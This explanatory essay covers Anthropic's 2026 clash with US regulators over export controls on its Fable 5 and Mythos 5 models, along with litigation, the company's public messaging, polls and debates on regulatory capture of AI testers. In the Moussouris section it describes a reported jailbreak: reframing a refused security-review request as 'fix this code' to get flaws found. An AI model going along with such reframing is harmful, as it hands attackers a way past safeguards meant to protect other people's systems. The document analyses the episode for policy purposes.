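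A company can also bring a constitutional claim, such as retaliation. Lin had already ruled that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic once, but the evidence of motive was much weaker in June. Trump and Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's views in the posts announcing the February penalties. In June, officials could point to a specific report from Amazon, and David Sacks maintained that they had issued the order "reluctantly", the Miami Herald reported.

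Time was the other obstacle to suing over the controls. Lin's first ruling came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a federal court. If Anthropic had filed on Monday, June 15, and a judge had moved at the same speed, the first ruling would have come on July 2, two days after Commerce lifted the controls. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but the D.C. Circuit had just shown that it was reluctant to override a national security decision before hearing the full case. A final judgment would have taken until December at the pace of the Pentagon cases.

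Anthropic could wait during the Pentagon cases because it was still selling Claude to nearly everyone else. Under the June order it could not sell Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anybody, and each week in court would have given customers more time to get used to a competitor's products. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a flagship product that the government had switched off indefinitely would have been harder to explain in a prospectus than the Pentagon litigation. That litigation doesn't seem to have frightened investors much, since Anthropic went public on November 19 while it was unresolved and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

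The two demands also differed in kind, since the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon a public commitment, while Commerce wanted a better safeguard, which engineers could build. A court win against Commerce might not have helped for long, because the department could have issued a new order on firmer legal grounds. A loss would have confirmed that it has the power to restrict access to a hosted model, which is still in doubt. A company that expects to release another powerful model within months may prefer to avoid a ruling on that question.

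Negotiation is not always the right choice. If Commerce had kept the models offline through the summer, waiting for a judge would have seemed a much smaller drawback, and Anthropic would probably have had to sue.

### Suing some departments while working with others

Axios reported that before Amodei's April meeting with Wiles and Bessent, Anthropic and the White House tried to limit their talks to how departments other than the Pentagon might use Mythos, and to leave the Pentagon dispute to the courts. Those departments' interest in the model helped. One official said that "every agency except [the Department of] War" wanted to use Anthropic. Another complained that the company was using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the government", but admitted that this was working.

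Anthropic's lawsuit and its negotiations involved some of the same departments. Its California suit named Commerce and Treasury as defendants, along with many other agencies that had followed Trump's ban. Bessent had announced on March 2 that Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products, then met Amodei in April and received Amazon's warning in June. Lutnick negotiated the return of Fable 5 with Anthropic while it was suing his department. In August Lin ruled against Treasury but in favour of Commerce, because Commerce's steps against Anthropic were not a final decision. Five days later Lutnick said publicly that he trusted the company, and neither he nor Bessent seems to have held the lawsuit against it.

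Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, gave one reason the departments took different approaches in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. She said that an agency that regulates through a contract effectively sets policy for the whole administration, and that other agencies look for exceptions because they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon". A company in a dispute with one department can therefore find allies in others if it sells something they need. A smaller developer with an ordinary model would be less likely to find them.

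The lawsuit still affected the talks, because anything the government did with Anthropic could become evidence. Lin cited the government's discussions about using Mythos in sensitive settings as a sign that nobody really feared sabotage. Every department that worked with the company therefore weakened the Pentagon's case, which may partly explain why Hegseth's hostility lasted. While relations were improving, he told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic. The Pentagon was also among the last to agree to Fable 5's return in June. Its concerns may have been purely technical, and no official has connected the delay with the litigation.

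What a company's people say can also be used against it. The government relied in court on a leaked memo in which Amodei told employees that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". Lin gave it little weight because nothing suggested that officials had seen it before the designation. If Anthropic had sued over the export order, its engineers would have had to explain the weak points of Fable 5's safeguards to government testers while government lawyers prepared to defend the ban. The engineers would probably have said less, and the repair would have taken longer.

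Anthropic kept suing the Pentagon throughout. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reports that it filed a second petition against Hegseth's June 3 decision within days of the export order. The filing protected Anthropic's existing case and did little to escalate the dispute. A new lawsuit against Lutnick would have been much more provocative, because he was the person who could end the export controls.

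### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Courts can only apply existing law, and export control law gives companies very little recourse. Anthropic called for a codified process and also drafted a bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress until Politico published the text on October 16.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

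The court requirement seems to be a response to the events of June. Under such a law, Lutnick would have had to take Amazon's finding to a judge, and Anthropic could have shown that older models did the same thing. The government would probably have lost. But the standard would also block the government in cases where it ought to act. A model that makes hacking somewhat easier for thousands of people may do enormous damage without causing any single catastrophe that officials can call imminent.

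The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposes a middle option that would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This seems better suited to emergencies. Commerce could still have taken Fable 5 offline on a Friday evening, but it would have had to give its reasons and defend them before a judge soon afterwards. A mistaken restriction would still harm the company while it lasted, so the proposal's fairness would depend heavily on how soon restrictions expired.

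### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Amodei proposed rules that look much stricter than the leaked bill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Criticism of the October bill may have pushed him toward a tougher position, though he had already called for a slowdown in September.

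David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His charge has some basis, because Anthropic would be helping to write rules for its own industry and can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators far more easily than a new laboratory can. Established companies rarely object to rules that their challengers can't afford, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all backed Amodei's September call.

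Some of the proposals, however, would hurt Anthropic first. The waiting period and the power to block training apply to companies with the strongest models, so they would slow the leaders while laboratories further behind caught up. Whether the plan favours incumbents depends mostly on the threshold, and a rule that covered only a handful of the largest developers would address much of Sacks' objection. His objection to government control is also a bit odd, because he had defended the June order, under which officials decided, without statutory guidance, when a company could sell its product.

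### Congress after the midterm elections

Congress had done little about any of this by December. According to the Center for American Progress, several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the secret voluntary framework. The Center also describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to govern frontier models. Neither has become law. A third bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle whether Commerce can control access to hosted models. If these bills don't pass before the current Congress ends in January, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

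Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The firm has an interest in the subject because its lawyers signed Anthropic's (2026) petition in the D.C. Circuit. A subpoena for the framework would make a real difference, because the committee could go to court if the administration refused to comply. The administration can ignore a senator's letter, and it has refused to release the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

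New legislation is less likely to succeed. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that strong AI laws have become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. A bill that makes the executive justify its restrictions to a judge would take away discretion that his administration has been using freely. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. A company whose model Commerce restricts in early 2027 would therefore probably face the same law that Anthropic faced in June.

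## Making the case to outside experts and the public

Neither the courts nor Congress offered Anthropic quick relief from the export order of June 2026, but the company could still argue its case in public. It started on the evening of the order, in the statement announcing that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were going offline. Over the next few days, its staff negotiated with officials while outside specialists told reporters that those officials had overreacted. One specialist had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request.

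### The statement of June 12

Anthropic had little choice but to say something publicly. A huge number of people were losing a product they had used that morning, and because the government's letter was confidential, they would otherwise have heard the reason only from anonymous officials.

But Anthropic also argued against the order when it explained the outage. It apologised to customers and said it would comply, but called the order a misunderstanding, described the reported jailbreaks as harmless or minor, and promised more details within 24 hours. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard.

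The statement did some good. Customers learned that a government order had caused the shutdown and that Anthropic's other models would keep working. Security specialists learned roughly what the technique was, so they could assess it. Anthropic also put its objections on record the same night, which might have helped if the company had later gone to court.

The main risk is that a public position is hard to abandon. Anthropic had said publicly that the finding revealed nothing specific to Mythos and did not justify a recall. Making large changes to its safeguards after that would look like an admission that officials had been right, while making small ones would lead officials to think it was still dismissing them.

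Anthropic's earlier publicity made it harder to persuade outside experts and the public. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with the cynics who treat the company's warnings as marketing. It points out that Anthropic had called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly only two months before releasing Fable 5. Anthropic could answer that Fable 5's guardrails made it safe enough to release, but officials were worried about a hole in those guardrails.

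### What Katie Moussouris concluded

Few people would take Anthropic's word about its own product, so the company privately gave Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris and asked what she thought. She published her opinion in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post for Luta Security, the security firm she runs.

According to Moussouris, Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Some of the code was new and contained flaws the researchers had planted. She concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and test the fix. She also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying to would only make the model less useful for defence.

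She is right that defenders make such requests every day. But as *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out, a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses in someone else's code. Fable 5 can't see whether the person plans to use the answer for defense or attack. Her prediction about a repair was about half right. Anthropic's new classifier did block the technique almost every time in the company's tests, but it also refused harmless coding requests more often.

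Moussouris was well qualified and somewhat independent of Anthropic. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and she created the Pentagon's first programme to reward people who report security flaws. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In July, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she attacked the new safeguards as "friendly fire" against defenders and mocked a biological-weapons filter that a question about bee flatulence could trigger.

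Still, Anthropic chose her, and it could probably have guessed what she would say. She had spent years helping renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, after its 2013 wording accidentally covered legitimate security work. Both her defence of Fable 5 in June and her criticism in July reflected her view that the model should face fewer restrictions. She seems to have been independent of Anthropic but not neutral about export controls.

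As far as Moussouris knew, she was also the only outside expert who had read the paper. A Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that "a lot of cybersecurity experts who have seen the report" thought the government had overreacted. The reporter may have known of other readers, or may have been counting people who had only heard about the paper from Moussouris or Anthropic.

### The open letter

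On Sunday, June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published a letter asking Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross to lift the controls. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) reported more than 50 signatories, and SC Media later counted 126. They included at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. Moussouris signed, as did Joe Levy of the security firm Sophos, Zoom's security chief Sandra McLeod, and Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer.

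The signatories argued that reviewing code for flaws is not an offensive capability, and agreed with Anthropic that other models could do it as well. They added that Chinese open models were only months behind the best American ones. They wanted the government to base any restriction on scientific evidence and to go no further than public safety required.

AI Village, which runs public red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference, helped draft the letter but conceded more to the government in its own statement, *On Fable and Export Controls*. The group says it understands Lutnick's concern that determined attackers can get past guardrails, having demonstrated such failures itself. Like Anthropic, it objects that every large language model has this weakness.

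Other specialists criticised the letter. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, thought the letter's statements "contradict each other". He pointed out that even if the controls ended, most defenders would lack access to Mythos's cyber abilities, which Anthropic reserved for Glasswing members. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, complained that some signatories were playing down offensive abilities that they had previously presented as a threat.

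Korman had noticed a real tension between two of the signatories' claims. They called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but also said it was dangerous to take them away from defenders. Both claims could be true if the models were somewhat better than the rest. Joshua Saxe, a signatory who runs technology at Abundant Security, told Reuters that Mythos was almost definitely the best model for finding bugs but only "an incremental advance" over models already available. If he was right, defenders had lost only an incremental advantage, and any evidence that attackers gained little from Fable 5 also weakened the signatories' case that defenders badly needed it.

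A bigger limitation of the letter as evidence is that, according to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's paper. She took their willingness to sign anyway as showing how much the models mattered to their work. The letter therefore shows that many experienced defenders valued these models and knew of others that could do similar things, but it does not amount to 126 independent reviews of Amazon's finding. Some signatories also worked for companies with ties to Anthropic, such as Google, a Glasswing partner.

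Stamos told Reuters, based on conversations with people involved, that Anthropic and the third party that reported the problem disagreed about how serious it was. If he was right, the people who ran the tests did not think the result was trivial. Amazon has declined to discuss it, so the public has not heard the testers' reasons.

### How officials reacted

Officials took the publicity badly. Axios reported that Anthropic's post about the Amazon finding "added fuel to the fire" because it seemed dismissive. The "radical Democrat" they complained about was Moussouris, and Chris Krebs, who praised her, had lost his government post after contradicting Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election, as Kahn explains.

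The officials' complaint about her politics did not rebut her account of the prompts. But Anthropic needed to persuade those officials, and it could have shown the paper to two or three specialists, including someone the administration was likely to trust. A former NSA official such as Nguyen would have been an obvious candidate. Having more expert readers would also have made the assessment more convincing to everyone else.

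It is unclear whether Anthropic consulted Moussouris before or after the order. Axios' account puts the consultation after the models went offline. Moussouris wrote that Anthropic had shared the paper and that "nobody expected" an export control, which suggests she received it earlier. Kahn took the Axios story to mean that consulting her might have helped cause the order, but Axios said it made matters worse afterwards. Neither story shows that officials knew about her before Lutnick sent his letter.

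David Sacks made a more substantial complaint on X the day after the order. Besides accusing Anthropic of putting its product before safety, he said the company had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. His argument depends on the bypass having given access to Mythos's special abilities, which Anthropic denied.

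Administration officials argued their case in public too, though not always consistently. Sacks also insisted that the order was unrelated to the administration's earlier fights with the company. Defense Secretary Hegseth made that harder to believe. The Washington Examiner reported that he discussed the order alongside the Pentagon's own break with Anthropic and spoke of "the right move".

### Whether publicity brought out the evidence

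In Anthropic's favour, the publicity revealed technical details that would otherwise have stayed private. Within days, anyone could read the two prompts, try them on another model and decide whether "cyberweapon" was a fair description. Because Fable 5 was offline, publishing the prompts gave attackers little immediate help.

The government released nothing comparable. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the letter, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). CAISI could have offered a less self-interested view than the company's, but officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its test results. On June 26, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios a letter about the reported instruction. If government testers can't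 publish and the company also stays quiet, outsiders have almost nothing on which to base a judgment.

However, the publicity revealed only one side's evidence, through a reader that side had chosen. It did not make officials disclose the tests they said they had run.

There is little sign that it shortened the order either. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. He did not lift them until Anthropic had tightened its safeguards, a change that Moussouris had said would only harm defenders. The signatories got the models back, but little else that they had asked for. They had wanted an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks, and by August the administration had adopted a secret one.

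### Customers and foreign governments

Businesses that used Fable 5 had more practical worries than the jailbreak. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality. Hospitals and banks, for example, don't normally check this before an employee uses a chatbot.

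Software developers worried about losing a tool for repairing code. AI Village argued that attackers now exploit newly reported flaws so quickly that many independent and open-source developers rely on coding agents, and that many of these developers are not US citizens. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

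Anthropic argued publicly that the bypass was trivial and that officials had overreacted, but this could do little to reassure foreign governments. If the company was right, Washington had cut off its allies overnight for a trivial reason, which is more alarming than being cut off for a good one. By June 16, Fortune had run a story about a global scramble for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country controls itself. Anthropic's argument may have helped its reputation for safety, but it also drew attention to the risk of depending on an American supplier.

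### What polls found

Unlike open letters, which come from people who already follow the subject closely, polls reach people who mostly don't. Three polls from 2026 bear on these disputes. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, covers the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, covers government review and dates from just before the June order. The polling firm Verasight asked about Fable 5 in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), while the controls were in force.

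| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | 1,976 US adults | Whether penalising Anthropic is government overreach or necessary for national security | 47% overreach, 29% necessary |
| AIPI, June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters | Whether review of advanced models before release should be voluntary or required | 65% required, 22% voluntary, 14% not sure |
| Verasight, June 18–19 | 1,690 US adults | "Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | 30% US government, 14% Anthropic, 56% not familiar enough to say |
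| Verasight, June 18–19 | 1,690 US adults | Who should generally have the final say in AI safety disputes | 49% government, 15% AI companies, 35% not sure |

Verasight found that 56% of its respondents had no opinion on the Fable 5 dispute, which is not surprising when only 51% had heard of Claude. The firm's write-up, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), reported that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic, but its text did not mention the 56%. A later summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), includes the figure. Republicans favoured the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, so party loyalty probably explains some of the gap in trust.

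The wording matters for other results too. Verasight found that 81% supported letting the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". In June the two sides disagreed about whether anyone had found such a risk. AIPI's respondents supported export controls on AI for "China, Russia, and other adversary nations" by 64% to 16%, but Commerce had also shut out allies and foreign engineers living in California.

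In ITIF's poll, more people sided with Anthropic than with the government, which looks like the opposite of Verasight's result. Perhaps people supported whoever wanted tighter limits. In February that was Anthropic, which refused to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in June it was the government. This is only a guess, because the two polls used different questions and different samples. ITIF also interviewed people two days before Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties, when the government had only threatened them.

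Many people who want the government to have this power doubt that the government will use it well. In a CBS News poll, most people in every age group and at every education level did not expect government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

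In the Verasight survey, 43% thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. The most popular ideas didn't rely on the word of either companies or officials. Requiring companies to publish their safety test results and having independent evaluators review the most powerful systems before deployment each had 89% support. A company that takes a dispute with officials to the public will therefore find that most people aren't following it and that many distrust the company's motives.

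### OpenAI's milder public line

OpenAI also criticised the government in public while it was negotiating, but more gently. Axios reported that when OpenAI announced the limited preview of GPT-5.6, it objected to such reviews but said it believed the administration still cared about American competitiveness, and that it was working with officials on "a repeatable process" for future releases. The criticism probably didn't surprise officials, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told employees in a memo quoted by Axios that OpenAI had made its objection clear to the government. By July 9 Altman was describing a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent, Fortune (2026) reported.

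OpenAI was not obviously more deferential than Anthropic on the substance. Anthropic had said that the government should have legal power to block unsafe models, while OpenAI complained that the review kept good tools from people who needed them. OpenAI also published an assessment that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. But although it criticised the review procedure, it did not say that officials had misjudged the model.

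We can't conclude from the comparison that a gentler statement on June 12 would have brought Fable 5 back sooner. OpenAI had no public accusation to rebut and no product offline, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It was not suing the Pentagon, and a source told Axios that it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. Despite OpenAI's milder tone, a White House official publicly denied its account that the government had given it a green light.

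OpenAI criticised the review while it was under way and released its model two weeks later, so officials evidently tolerated some public dissent. A company in Anthropic's position could have explained the outage and objected to the procedure that Friday night, then waited to argue about the jailbreak until its engineers had met the government's testers on Monday. But Sacks' version would then have gone largely unanswered all weekend.

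## Judging whether a review is independent

Verasight found that most Americans want independent evaluators to review the most powerful AI systems. But a government review can fail to be independent in two opposite ways. The agency may depend so much on a company's engineers, computing power and test methods that its staff come to see the risk as the company does. Or officials may use the review to reward companies they like and punish those they don't.

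Reducing either developer influence or political influence over reviewers can increase the other. In November, ABC News said that CAISI staff were reporting to the White House. This probably makes it harder for a developer to win them over, but easier for a politician to pressure them.

### Research on regulatory capture

When David Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture, he was using the oldest version of the idea, which comes from the economist George Stigler. Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies support strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep newcomers out. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company hasn't captured an agency by persuading it of something true,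 even if it sent many engineers to do so.

The definition is sensible but hard to apply. Judging whether Anthropic's engineers captured CAISI in June requires knowing whether Fable 5 was safe enough to return, and the government has not published the test results that might show this.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all. The use of rules to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews, and one of those experts thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies influence policy through agenda-setting, or steering officials toward some problems and away from others. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews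 and companies' control over information in nine.

A former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better statistics than officials do. By that account, Anthropic shifted the June dispute to the area where it had the greatest advantage when it sent engineers to Washington. It still didn't win immediately, because the agencies rejected its first fix.

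Most of the interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy. But they spoke before the current review system existed, and none of them thought companies were trying to shape the institutions that would carry out such reviews. Two years later, Anthropic promised the agencies technical staff, computing power and test tools, and drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks. CAISI is so small that it can hardly turn down such help, and it could come to rely on Anthropic for much of what it needs to test Anthropic's models.

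This dependence could distort a result without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a model breaks into a test network, and the company's engineer points out, correctly, that a real network would have had stronger defences. A faulty setting then makes the model fail a similar task, but nobody looks for the fault because everyone was hoping the model would fail. Each decision is defensible, but together they make the model look safer than it is. Testers can reduce the problem by choosing their tests and recording the results before the company's engineers comment.

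The more recent *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI is especially prone to capture. It identifies three conditions that increase the risk: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Frontier models meet all three. The paper cites a 2025 article by Thomas Metcalf that makes the same argument about AI safety.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often capture appears in the news. They listed 27 patterns of capture and found 249 cases in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common cases involved either narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" or companies' avoidance of existing laws. The count shows that journalists often report such behaviour, but not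 how often it changes a policy. It also concerns lobbying over legislation much more than model testing.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that concern should extend beyond AI companies, because lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies all have reasons to want a central AI regulator on their side. It adds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. That point looks weaker now that the heads of several leading laboratories have backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. But the warning about other interests fits the events of June fairly well, because the report that led to the export order came from Amazon, a large technology company with interests of its own.

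### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known American case of a regulator depending on a manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees carry out many of its safety checks. They did this work on the government's behalf, but Boeing still paid them.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and some of the FAA officials who assessed the plane did not know about the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

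The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about a simulator test and did not tell the agency. In that test, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and considered the outcome catastrophic. The committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much.

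An AI agency could repeat the mistake about the late change if it tested an early version of a model and relied on the company to say what changed in the final one. Otherwise the comparison is fairly loose. Boeing's employees made findings on the government's behalf, whereas Anthropic promised only to have its staff work alongside the evaluators, and there is no report that CAISI lets them sign off on results. The FAA could also refuse to certify a plane, while CAISI can't stop a release. A government tester can try thousands of hostile prompts on a model in a day, which is much easier than finding a rare fault in an airliner.

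The FAA was also too lenient with Boeing, while Anthropic complained that Commerce had been too harsh. But AI reviews may be more vulnerable to capture in one respect, because AI testers have few settled standards. A company that offers them a ready-made way to measure risk can therefore have a lot of influence. The FAA had detailed written standards, though it applied them poorly to the MAX.

### Staff who move between laboratories and CAISI

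An agency can rely less on companies' engineers by hiring its own, but many qualified engineers have worked at the companies. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed that office, later joined Anthropic.

Interviewees in the study by Wei and colleagues disagreed about how much this movement mattered, and some did not consider it a major problem. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few experts were independent of the industry. Another predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by companies. An official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer without ever receiving an offer.

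In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, and replaced him almost immediately. A Commerce official said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

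There are good reasons not to let someone review a company he has just left. But if the Post is right, the objection was to Anthropic in particular, which was then suing the Pentagon. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and neither account mentions an objection to that. A neutral rule would treat every laboratory the same, for instance by barring new officials from reviewing their former employers for two years. It would also have let CAISI keep a director who knew how such models are built.

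His replacement, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and had held several government science posts. Axios reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former engineering dean at Purdue University, took over when Fall resigned. Neither man came from a frontier laboratory, so CAISI's leaders are less likely to share a company's view of its own product. But an office that keeps changing its leader may rely more on the people who stay, including the companies' engineers.

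The public record does not show how many of CAISI's testers used to work for the companies they test, or whether they must stay out of those companies' reviews.

### Whether the reviews amount to licensing

Officials can use a review to reward or punish companies only if companies can't easily ignore it. In its August analysis, the Center for American Progress argues that companies can't. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but says the steps together let the administration determine which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it.

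Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, also wrote an October article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, about a "de facto" licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The two articles present one person's argument, but people with quite different politics agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, calls the June 2 executive order an involuntary preapproval regime and cites the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

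The administration replies that the system is voluntary. On the day Trump signed the order, Sacks wrote that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing, preclearance or permitting regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). In July a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases. But the same story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves.

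The administration is right about the text of the order. No official is known to have formally refused a release under the framework, and no statute penalises a developer for skipping it. But any company considering a launch without officials' consent now has to think about what happened to Fable 5, so "licensing in practice" describes its situation quite well, even though the phrase is legally inaccurate.

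The difference matters because a real licensing system would normally give companies more protection. The government would publish its criteria, issue a written decision and allow an appeal. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without authority from Congress, and that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt. By keeping the reviews voluntary, officials avoid a legal challenge and most of the duties of a licensing authority.

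Some critics would therefore prefer a mandatory system. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a voluntary review can't bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind about cooperating. It considers cybersecurity a good place to start because tests can show fairly objectively whether a model can exploit a flaw. The Fable 5 dispute suggests this is too optimistic, since both sides accepted that the model had found flaws but still disagreed about whether that made it dangerous.

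Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, objected to how officials made the decision. He called the return of Fable 5 "good news" but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox, a secure email company that quoted his LinkedIn post. He also complained that the same bureau let companies export advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

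His criticism applies well to the terms that ended the export order. Anthropic's promises appeared in a letter to one company, so a rival that made the same promises would have no assurance of the same treatment. Case-by-case deals let officials respond to a new danger before anyone has written a rule for it, but they also let officials be generous to a friendly company without having to explain why.

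### Whether officials have used reviews to punish

Anthropic's history with the administration makes it reasonable to suspect that the order was punishment. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority seemed to have become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is more cautious, calling the order arbitrary but saying it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

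In October, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's side of its dispute with Anthropic, gave critics more reason to worry when he said export controls can keep AI labs in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. Michael does not run export controls and spoke four months after the order, so his remarks don't show why Commerce issued it. They do suggest that at least one senior official sees the controls as a way to discipline companies, which is a much broader purpose than keeping models from foreign military intelligence.

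Other facts count against the idea that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, while Anthropic was still suing the government. OpenAI also had to restrict a model, although its relations with the administration were much better. The Center for American Progress, which is very critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

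The paper's larger concern is what officials could do with this power in the future. It describes a hypothetical case in which a president holds back one company's model but lets a competitor his family has invested in release its own. Nobody has reported such a case, but if it happened under secret rules, the company might not be able to tell it from an ordinary safety decision.

### What smaller developers can't see

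A more immediate complaint from smaller developers is that they can't find out what the rules are. A source told Nolan that officials presented the framework in August to only a handful of companies. Developers who weren't among them worry that the largest companies are privately shaping rules for the whole industry.

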